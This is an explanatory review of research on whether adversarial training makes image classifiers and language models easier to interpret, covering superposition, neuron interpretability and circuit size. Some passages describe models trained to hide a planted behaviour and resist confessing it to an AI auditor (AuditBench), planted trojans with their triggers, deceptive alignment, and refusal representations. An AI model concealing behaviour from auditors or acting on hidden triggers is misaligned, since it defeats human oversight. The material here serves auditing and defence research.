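Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used SAEs but found that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. They first add up each SAE entry's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives the entry's share *p*ᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

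$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If four entries each have a quarter of the activity, *F* is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6, because rarely used entries count for less. Bereska and colleagues divide *F* by the number of units to measure superposition. With two units, these examples give 2 and 1.3. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

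They trained networks of several types and sizes with PGD attacks. The table shows how the number of effective features changed compared with standard training.

| Task or layer | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Up to twice as many |
| Ten-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Up to 60% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
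| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, middle layers | Little change |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Up to four times as many |

The effect also depended on network size. On MNIST, single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 hidden units gained features even with ten classes. When Bereska and colleagues narrowed the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its usual width, the deep layers no longer gained features.

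Bereska and colleagues explain this by how much spare capacity a network has. If the task is easy for it, which they call abundance, the network can add features that help it resist attacks. If the task already strains its capacity, which they call scarcity, the network has to drop features, as in the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis.

Some of Bereska and colleagues' results don't fit this account. In three-class tasks, mild adversarial training raised the number of effective features, and stronger training lowered it below the starting point. Some two-class networks had fewer effective features than comparable three-class ones. Spare capacity alone also doesn't explain why the early and deep layers of one ResNet changed in opposite directions. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers are easier to attack because they process fine detail, while deep layers can safely add features.

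The increase in superposition in deep layers is a problem for the idea that robust networks are easier to interpret because they have less superposition. Engstrom and colleagues got their recognizable visualizations from the last layer before the class scores. If superposition rises there, something else must make the visualizations clearer, such as a change in what the features respond to. However, they used networks trained on ImageNet, whose deep layers may behave differently.

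### Do the ResNet-18 results conflict?

Both ResNet-18 results could be right, because the tasks differ. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a ResNet-18 probably has less spare capacity on ImageNet. If so, it should lose features under adversarial training, according to Bereska and colleagues' account.

The studies also measure different things. Reconstruction error with a fixed number of entries depends mainly on how many features are active at once, while the number of effective features depends on how many the layer uses across all images. The table shows an invented example of a 50-unit layer in which every feature is equally active overall.

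| Measure | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Features used across all images | 100 | 400 |
| Features active on each image | 20 | 5 |
| Active features that an SAE with 8 entries must leave out | 12 | 0 |
| Effective features per unit | 2 | 8 |

Superposition would seem to have fallen if judged by reconstruction error, but to have risen fourfold if judged by the number of effective features. Neither directly measures how much the feature directions overlap, which determines interference in the toy networks.

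Applying both measures to the same networks could separate these explanations. Researchers could train standard and robust ResNet-18s on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, along with underfitted standard networks that match the robust ones in accuracy. If reconstruction error fell while effective features rose in the same layer, the two measures would reflect different properties. If the measures agreed but the direction of change depended on the number of classes, task difficulty would be the better explanation.

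Bereska and colleagues propose training a single SAE on a standard and a robust network together. This would show whether the robust network keeps the standard network's features and adds variants of them, or replaces them with different ones.

All these measurements assume that features correspond to directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, casts doubt on this with experiments on language models. Adding a single vector to a model's activations steered the model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. Two vectors that each steered the model towards one task steered it towards an unrelated task when added together. If image classifiers behave similarly, counting directions may not measure how many features the network represents.

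### Are ordinary neurons already understandable?

Reducing superposition would help interpretability only if superposition is why ordinary networks are hard to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that it mostly isn't. Cammarata had helped find one of the best-known examples of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but now calls that example a misreading because no later neurons read the combination back out.

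The circuit came from Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

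Cammarata also estimates how many neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have a single job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that appear to mix topics started with one topic and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

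*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of only what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. The questions look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John" (the software is John the Ripper). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

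Two other studies suggest that people can analyse language models through their neurons without first training an SAE. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized "expert" parts of a Qwen model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have one dominant role, though some have several unrelated ones. Lewis, a co-author of the second paper, had earlier argued alongside Gorton that superposition causes adversarial examples.

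A small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a single prediction may depend on too many of them for a person to follow.

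The 90% figure is less certain than the finding that few neurons contribute unrelated concepts at once. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it. The essay also conflicts somewhat with Zimmermann and colleagues' automated scores, in which GoogLeNet ranked first, but those scores average over the whole network and Cammarata's complaint is about GoogLeNet's late layers.

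A network can have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so the class directions cannot all be at right angles. An attacker could exploit that overlap even if every unit had one clear meaning. So adversarial training might reduce interference without making the units easier to understand.

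If most neurons are already understandable, there is less for adversarial training to improve. This would fit Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment with photographs, in which robust and standard units were about equally easy to predict. Cammarata's results with Inception-V1 suggest that architectural changes can make late layers clearer without adversarial training. Comparing standard and adversarially trained versions of that improved network would show how much adversarial training still helps.

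## Are the circuits of adversarially trained language models easier to recover?

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. Elimadi found that adversarial training reduced superposition in small artificial networks, but left open whether this would make real models easier to interpret. A follow-up, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), compared standard and robust versions of a small language model. The robust version had simpler activations, but its circuit was clearly smaller only when the circuit had to reproduce at least 90% of the behaviour.

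### How to find a circuit

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, and some backup heads take over only when researchers remove the main ones.

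Automated methods treat the model as a graph. For GPT-2 Small, the graph has 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs (blocks that process each position separately) and 32,491 connections. Elimadi used EAP-IG, a method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) that requires a contrasting prompt for each original one. Elimadi created these by swapping the two names, which makes "John" the right answer.

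EAP-IG scores each connection by estimating how much the answer would change if the connection carried its value from the contrasting prompt. It multiplies the difference in the connection's value between the two prompts by the gradient of the loss. It averages that gradient over several points between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. Measuring the change directly would require a separate run for each connection.

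The researcher then keeps the *k* connections with the largest scores, ignoring their signs, and gives all the others their values from the contrasting prompt. The share of the behaviour that survives is

$$F(k)=\frac{Y_k-Y_{\text{contrast}}}{Y_{\text{original}}-Y_{\text{contrast}}}$$

where *Y* is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose *Y* is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the contrasting one. A circuit that gives 2.4 has restored 5.4 of the 6 points, or 90%. At 50% it would have no preference between the names, and at 70% it would still choose "Mary", but by a smaller margin.

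### Matching the two models

Comparing circuits makes sense only if both models can do the task. Elimadi first tried training from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens, but the standard model chose the right name only 55.4% of the time. For the final experiment, Elimadi therefore took seven copies of the released GPT-2 Small and trained them further on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. One copy was trained in the standard way and six were trained adversarially.

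The attacks changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as with a pixel. A ten-step PGD attack could move each embedding by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length. The loss on attacked text made up 20% or 50% of the training loss, and the loss on ordinary text made up the rest.

All seven models still chose the right name on 99.4% to 99.6% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 99.7% for the original GPT-2 Small. To exclude models that resist only weak attacks, Elimadi required each model's losses under one-step and ten-step attacks to be within 0.1 of each other. Four of the six adversarially trained models passed. The main comparison uses the most robust of these four, which was trained with the 10% budget and with half of its loss coming from attacked text. The ten-step attack raised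 its loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 for the standard model.

These checks use the same kind of attack as the training did, so they don't show that the model resists reworded text. Accuracy near 100% could also hide a difference in how strongly the two models prefer the right name, and *F*(*k*) measures that preference.

### Simpler activations

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the activations at one layer in the second half of each model. Their average reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model (1.1293 against 1.1601), and the ranges across three training seeds did not overlap. Fewer of their features were active at the words that matter for the task in the robust model, 1,196 compared with 1,612 in the other model.

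The robust model also needed fewer features to account for 90% of the total estimated influence on the answer, 276 compared with 343. But these are similar shares of each model's active features, 23% and 21%. The robust model therefore had fewer features to inspect because fewer were active, not because the influence was more concentrated.

A measure that doesn't use sparse autoencoders gave a consistent result. In the more robust models, the variance of the activations fell more steeply from the highest-variance direction to the lowest. This makes it unlikely that the result is an artifact of how the autoencoders were trained. But, as with Gorton and Lewis's image classifiers, the cause could be redundancy rather than less superposition.

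### Two readings of one curve

The table shows the share of the behaviour that circuits of different sizes restored.

| Connections kept | Share of all connections | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.8% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
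| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model needed 512 connections to restore 70% of the behaviour, while the robust model needed 1,000. Both models needed 1,000 to restore 85%. The standard model needed 4,000 to restore 90% and 16,000 to restore 95%, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000.

Whether the robust model's circuit is "simpler" therefore depends on how complete the explanation has to be. The standard model is easier to study if a rough account using a few hundred connections is enough, but the robust model is easier if the account must be nearly complete. Elimadi counts a subset as a circuit only if it restores at least 85%, and so concludes that robust training makes high-faithfulness circuits smaller. Hanna and colleagues also aimed for 85%, but with only 1% to 2% of the connections, and neither the standard nor the robust model came close to 85% with 512 connections.

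Which model has the larger area under the curve depends on the scale used for circuit size. Elimadi used a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling in size equal weight, and got 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses a linear scale. On that scale, Elimadi's values give areas of about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one, because circuits of more than 1,000 connections take up 97% of the axis.

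*MIB* also measures the area between the curve and full behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests that this second measure is better for explaining the whole algorithm, while the first is better for finding the parts that help the model perform well. Here both measures rank the two models the same way because neither curve rises above 1.

The ratios at 90% and 95% make the difference between the models look larger than the curves do. With 1,000 connections, the models are only four percentage points apart. The standard model's curve is almost flat from there to 8,000 connections, so gaining even a few points takes many more connections.

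The robust model's curve also drops from 0.97 at 2,000 connections to 0.92 at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 connections, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold. Adding connections can lower the score because the ranking ignores signs, so some of the added connections work against the right answer.

Even 1,000 connections are too many to read as an explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, pursued readable circuits directly by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that match natural concepts, joined by a few interpretable connections. The sparsity made the models less capable, and the researchers have not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the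 circuits readable.

### Other attack strengths, another corpus and a second task

Elimadi repeated the measurements on all the adversarially trained models and on a new pair trained on FineWeb, a different collection of web text. The table shows the number of connections needed at each level.

| Models | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust, passed the attack check (4 models) | 512–1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000 |
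| Robust, failed the attack check (2 models) | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard, FineWeb | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Robust, FineWeb | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The robust models' advantage at 90% and 95% held in every comparison, but the standard model's advantage at 70% reversed on FineWeb. The FineWeb pair deserves more weight than one comparison in seven, because the other six robust models are all compared with the same standard model. If that model happened to have an unusually large circuit, all six comparisons would be wrong in the same way.

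None of the models were trained on random changes to the embeddings. Testing such a model would show whether the smaller circuits require worst-case attacks or whether random changes of the same size would also produce them.

The second task, Greater-Than, gives the model text such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and tests whether it continues with a later year. The score is the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. It fell from 0.671 in the standard model to 0.442 in the robust one, and more robust models tended to score lower.

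The robust model again needed fewer connections to restore 95% of its behaviour, 2,000 compared with 8,000. But its circuit could be smaller simply because the model is worse at the task, so Elimadi doesn't use this task as evidence for the main claim. The gap also depends on the 95% threshold. The standard model had already reached 94% with 2,000 connections, and both models needed 256 to reach 90%.

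### How much depends on the method

The tested sizes roughly double at each step, so the sizes that tie at 85% could actually differ by almost a factor of two. The gaps at 90% and 95% on the name task are too large to result from this spacing. Elimadi ran each circuit search only once, on 200 prompts, which is a more serious concern.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable EAP-IG circuits are in GPT-2 Small and two Llama models, on these two tasks and a third. When they resampled the prompts, two circuits for the same behaviour shared on average only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest requiring at least 80% overlap to call a circuit stable.

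Circuit size can vary too. In one of the Llama models, six variants of the method found Greater-Than circuits that had nearly the same error but ranged from 10 to 28 connections. Elimadi used the same settings for both models, so this variation would bias the comparison only if the settings suited one model better.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits and recommends analysing them separately. Elimadi combined two templates that differ in the order of the names. If the robust model reuses more connections across the two templates, its combined circuit would be smaller even if neither separate circuit was. *Demystifying Variance* also introduces CEAP, a method whose circuits are at least as stable as those of EAP-IG and about as faithful, so repeating the comparison with CEAP would be a good second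 test.

The score also depends on what replaces the discarded connections. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the replacement method can greatly alter a circuit's score. Elimadi used only values from the contrasting prompt.

Elimadi also tried a second scoring method, EAP-GP, but it performed badly on both models, possibly because of a bug. Another test looked for backup components like those Wang and colleagues had found. It favoured the standard model, but only for sets of 10 to 14 components that fell far short of the full behaviour, so it doesn't show how the models compare at the levels where the robust model did better.

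### Other tools on adversarially trained language models

Earlier studies of text classifiers gave mixed results. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) found that LIME's word scores were more faithful for adversarially trained classifiers on three sentiment datasets. In *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022), ordinary adversarial training sometimes made word scores less consistent under attack.

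Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found no consistent gain in faithfulness from adversarial training and warn against comparing models by masking words. One of their classifiers for toxic comments gave the same answer on 86% of the comments however many words they masked. The explanations for those comments score badly on the test, although masking words rarely makes a harmless comment toxic. As with the Deletion test for images, the score mixes a property of the model with the quality of the explanation.

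In larger models, the effect may depend on where the attack is applied. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how Llama 2 7B internally separates harmful requests from harmless ones. After training against attacks on an internal layer, two directions captured about 75% of the variation in that difference. After training against attacks on the embeddings, as in Elimadi's experiment, the difference was about as spread out across directions as before. A tool that looks for a few important directions would therefore capture more of the difference after the first kind of training, but not after the second.

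Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, use "adversarial training" in another sense, to mean training a model not to confess a hidden behaviour when questioned. They gave an AI investigator various tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. With models that had learned the behaviour from documents and concealment from examples, the investigator succeeded in 40.2% of runs by chatting alone and 46.9% on average with a tool that uses the model's internals. When the training also penalized confessions, these tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. This was partly because the investigator sometimes followed false leads or failed to infer the right hypothesis from useful evidence.

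## Should models be adversarially trained to make them easier to interpret?

Some researchers want developers to train models adversarially to make them easier to inspect. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued for this in a 2023 series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence and discussed it in an interview with Filan (2023). The proposal can mean several things, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to another.

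### The case for it

Casper wants interpretability tools that help people find and fix faults, especially those that a test set won't reveal. One such fault is a trojan, a behaviour deliberately planted during training that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goal while people can still correct it.

Casper draws four links between interpretability and adversarial attacks, but only the first is a direct reason to train models adversarially for the sake of interpretability. First, robust networks are easier to interpret, and more interpretable networks tend to be more robust. Second, interpretability tools can help people design attacks, which is a good test of the tools because anyone who can exploit a network on purpose has understood something about it. Third, attacks can serve as interpretability tools,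 since an input that fools a network reveals something about what the network responds to. Fourth, Casper considers two methods uniquely suited to problems like deceptive alignment: reverse-engineering a network's internal computations, and latent adversarial training, which attacks the internal activations instead of the input.

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Casper co-wrote, classifies adversarial training as an intrinsic method. Intrinsic methods change how a network is built or trained to make it easier to understand, while post hoc methods, such as saliency maps, examine a finished network. For evidence, the survey relies mainly on Engstrom and colleagues' visualizations, but it also cites work in which robust networks were better models of human vision and easier to summarize as a graph of concepts.

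Filan offered a more general argument for intrinsic methods. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Filan also described a result that finding a trojan in a two-layer network is, in the worst case, as hard as a difficult graph problem, even with full access to the weights. Training networks to have a helpful structure might avoid such cases, but neither result shows that adversarial training provides that structure.

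Casper thinks AI safety researchers neglect intrinsic methods and would like to see several combined in one network. Adversarial training could be combined with sparse connections, separate modules and a bottleneck that discourages neurons from responding to unrelated things. Räuker and colleagues knew of no work devoted to how such methods interact.

Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, turned the idea into a research plan. Bereska proposed testing whether networks with more superposition are more vulnerable, and training standard and robust models on the same tasks to compare their circuits. The plan also included using knowledge of circuits to repair weak points, and attacking particular circuits to check explanations of them. Bereska and colleagues published measurements of superposition in 2025, and Elimadi compared the circuits of standard and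 robust language models in 2026. Elimadi also cites a 2024 study in which García-Carrasco and colleagues located the components of a GPT-2 Small circuit that adversarial examples affect, a first step towards such repairs.

### Three plans

What the proposal requires depends on which network people inspect and which one they use.

| Plan | Network people inspect | Network people use | What must be true |
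|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the robust model | Robust | Robust | It performs well enough |
| Study a robust stand-in | Robust | Standard | Both have learned similar features |
| Use attacks as a tool | Standard | Standard | People can understand the attacks |

Only the first two plans need a robust version of the model. The last one uses methods from research on adversarial attacks and can leave the model unchanged.

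### Attacks as an interpretability tool

Filan gave an example from the board game Go. Researchers had trained a program to beat the best Go-playing models. It was weak in general, and Filan thought a beginner could beat it after a day or two of lessons. But a decent player could study its games and copy its strategy, so the program had revealed a weakness in the models that people could understand.

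Ordinary adversarial perturbations of images rarely teach people this much because they look like noise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an image generator to make attacks that people can describe. They altered the numbers inside one of the generator's layers so that it drew a patch, and then pasted the patch into photographs. To find the alteration δ, they solved

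$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here *A* is the photograph *x* with the patch at location *l* after a transformation *t*, and *C* is the classifier under attack. The loss *L* is low when the classifier predicts the target class. The attacker can't choose the photograph, location or transformation, so they have to find a feature that works in many of them. The term *L*_reg penalizes fine-grained patterns. It can also include terms that make the patch look realistic and unlike the target class. These optional terms used adversarially trained classifiers, so robust networks helped explain a standard ResNet-50.

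Patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. To test whether the circles mattered, Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network had been 55% confident that the picture showed a bee. Afterwards, it was 97% confident that the picture showed a fly. This kind of check, called a copy/paste attack, is useful because a generated patch might contain hidden patterns that a natural object would not. But the published examples probably look more convincing than typical ones, because for each attack they are the six photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object most raised the network's confidence in the target class.

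In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search for natural objects with a method called SNAFUE. It generates ten patches and compares the classifier's activations for them with its activations for 265,457 natural images. It leaves out images that the classifier already associates with the target class and keeps the 300 closest matches. It pastes these into 50 photographs and returns the ten that work best.

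The researchers ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of classes that the classifier tends to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches it returned, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the target class itself. Many of the flaws were easy to describe. For example, adding a cat to a picture of an envelope made the classifier label it a carton. The method worked much worse for unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the classifier label clothing as vehicles and other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches reached a 50% success rate.

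### Can people find planted faults with these tools?

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, four of each of three types, in a standard ResNet-50 and tested whether interpretability tools helped people find them.

| Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted patch | A smiley emoji makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92.0–98.0% |
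| A style applied to the whole picture | An elephant-skin texture makes any picture "ice cream" | 82.0–100% |
| A natural object in the picture | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 30.8–42.8% |

Nine tools generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Feature-level attacks, SNAFUE and one form of feature visualization did best, but no tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. None worked on the style trojans. People who saw the pictures from all nine tools did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

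Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

These results favour attacks as a tool, but they also show that even the best tools are far from reliable. A planted trojan creates an unusually strong link between a trigger and a response, so real faults may be harder to find.

The benchmark would also be a useful first test of deploying robust models, because it measures whether people can find planted faults, not just how clear the pictures look. Researchers would plant the same trojans in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, check that the triggers still work, and repeat the survey. Several of the failed tools were forms of feature visualization, which gives much clearer pictures on robust networks. If people still couldn't find the triggers, the clearer pictures would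 be of little use for this purpose.

### Lost accuracy and extra computation

Adversarial training at an L2 budget of 3 lowers a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' Swin Transformer, trained with L∞ attacks, lost 7 points, and each batch took about four times as long as in standard training.

The most recent figures for language models come from Elimadi. An adversarially trained GPT-2 Small still chose the right name, but its score on the Greater-Than task fell by about a third. Even the mildest adversarial training lowered that score from 0.671 to 0.609.

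We estimate that each update in Elimadi's method takes nearly nine times as much computation as a standard one. The method takes ten attack steps and then trains on both the ordinary and the attacked text. In a standard update, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes about two thirds as much computation as a standard update. However, Elimadi started from a finished model and trained it on only a billion more tokens. A developer might likewise limit adversarial training to a final stage, although nobody knows whether this would work for a frontier model.

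Räuker and colleagues worry that developers won't adopt interpretability methods that make models weaker or more expensive. Casper accepts some loss of performance and wants researchers to look for the best compromise. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget may be one, since Lunk and colleagues found that it made gradients sparser on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy. Casper also suggests comparing how much different methods improve interpretability for the same loss of performance. Pruning, for example, might improve it less than adversarial training does.

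Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable if standard networks predict well partly because they use features that people can't recognize. Casper thinks Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled images supports this view. Filan replied that a pattern in mathematics can look arbitrary until someone finds the theorem that explains it, so people might come to understand these features in other terms. Casper agreed that this was possible but expected it to require a lot of automation. If people could understand these features, there would be less reason to remove them from the network.

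One reader of Casper's series argued that superposition could explain why adversarial examples are so common even if they are just errors. Casper replied that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though their narrower layers must hold more information per neuron. The disagreement matters because adversarial training may make a network give up useful patterns. A large enough network could become robust without this loss if attacks mainly exploit interference between features, but not if they mainly exploit the useful patterns themselves.

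### Attacks that the training leaves out

Adversarial training makes a network more robust to the attacks used in training, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to others. For example, a trojan patch of 64 × 64 pixels replaces 12,288 color values. If each changes by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 size of the change is about 33, more than ten times the typical training limit of 3. A network could therefore resist every attack within that limit and still mistake a bee for a fly when there is a traffic light in the image.

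Casper and colleagues (2021) recommend training on a broader range of attacks, and found that adversarial training helped against feature-level attacks too. But these attacks take longer to make and need more screening when they must meet several requirements at once, which could make training on them impractical at a large scale.

This objection is more serious for security than for interpretability, because a network doesn't have to resist every attack to have clearer features. It still matters to anyone who inspects a robust model and assumes no strange associations are left. Adversarial training can also hide an unwanted behaviour instead of removing it.

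### Learning about the wrong network

If people study a robust model but use a standard one, they may explain features that the standard model doesn't have and miss others that it does. This would be less of a problem if different networks tend to learn similar features, a hypothesis that Räuker and colleagues mention, because studying one model in depth would then teach people about others. Standard and robust networks do share many spurious correlations, but the hypothesis is least likely to hold for the features that adversarial training deliberately discourages.

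Copy/paste attacks can partly solve this problem. Studying a robust network might suggest, for instance, that bird feeders lead classifiers to predict "hummingbird". People can then paste a bird feeder into other photographs and see how the standard network responds. This would show if the idea is wrong for the standard network, but it can't reveal flaws that only the standard network has. Deploying the robust model or attacking the standard model directly avoids the problem altogether.

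### Gains that depend on the tool

Adversarial training helps plain gradient maps and feature visualizations much more than Grad-CAM or example photographs. A team that mainly looks at example photographs would therefore take on all the drawbacks of adversarial training and gain little. In Elimadi's main comparison, adversarial training made circuits smaller only when they had to reproduce at least 90% of the behaviour.

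Casper would choose the combination of training method and tools that best finds and fixes faults. Räuker and colleagues likewise treat a clear visualization as a hypothesis that someone must still test by predicting what the model will do. By that standard, the evidence for deploying robust models is thin, because most studies measured how clear or faithful an explanation was rather than whether it helped anyone repair a model.

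### Training for interpretability directly

Any gain in interpretability from adversarial training is a by-product, so training for interpretability directly may be more efficient. For example, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models with most of their weights set to zero and found readable circuits, but only in small, less capable models. One advantage of adversarial training is that developers can apply it to a finished model.

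In concept-based methods, people choose the meanings of neurons in advance. *Toward Transparent AI* describes networks with a bottleneck layer, where each neuron must match a human-labelled concept and the rest of the network has to work from those concepts. A weakness of this method is leakage, in which other information also gets through the layer. For example, a "red wing" neuron might output 0.8 for one species of bird and 0.9 for another, which would let later layers distinguish the species by the exact value. The label "red wing" would then be correct but would not explain the prediction. Unlike adversarial training, this method also requires a list of concepts.

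Other methods try to separate concepts without labels. Some make the neurons in a layer compete, so that a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. Casper cites Softmax Linear Units, an activation function that works this way, as a rare attempt by AI safety researchers to reduce superposition directly. The survey also cites a proof that no method can reliably separate concepts without labels unless it builds in assumptions about both the model and the data. Adversarial training builds in one such assumption, that small changes to the input shouldn't matter, but this alone doesn't require a network to represent each concept with its own neuron.

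Training for local features is a less developed idea. Colin and colleagues found that people understood vision transformers better when the models' features were active in small parts of the image, but they compared existing models and didn't train any for this.

Many interpretable designs also fail to scale. Capsule networks, which use groups of neurons to represent specific features, did well on handwritten digits, but as of the 2022 survey they had not been competitive on anything harder than CIFAR-10. Adversarial training has at least worked on ImageNet and on GPT-2 Small.

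There is little direct evidence about which approach gives the most interpretability for a given loss of performance. Moshe and colleagues' activation penalty did slightly better than adversarial training in one small network, with a smaller loss of accuracy, and Cammarata's results suggest that changing the architecture can help too. Neither study tested whether people could find planted faults more easily.

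### Have frontier laboratories tried it?

No frontier laboratory appears to have published a test of whether adversarial training makes its models easier to interpret. Elimadi, an independent researcher, believes the 2026 study is the first to compare the circuits of matched standard and adversarially trained language models. The study used GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters, and Elimadi presents it as a first step towards learning whether robustness can make models easier to audit.

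Laboratories have shown more interest in direct methods. Softmax Linear Units came from Anthropic, and the work on weight-sparse transformers came from OpenAI.
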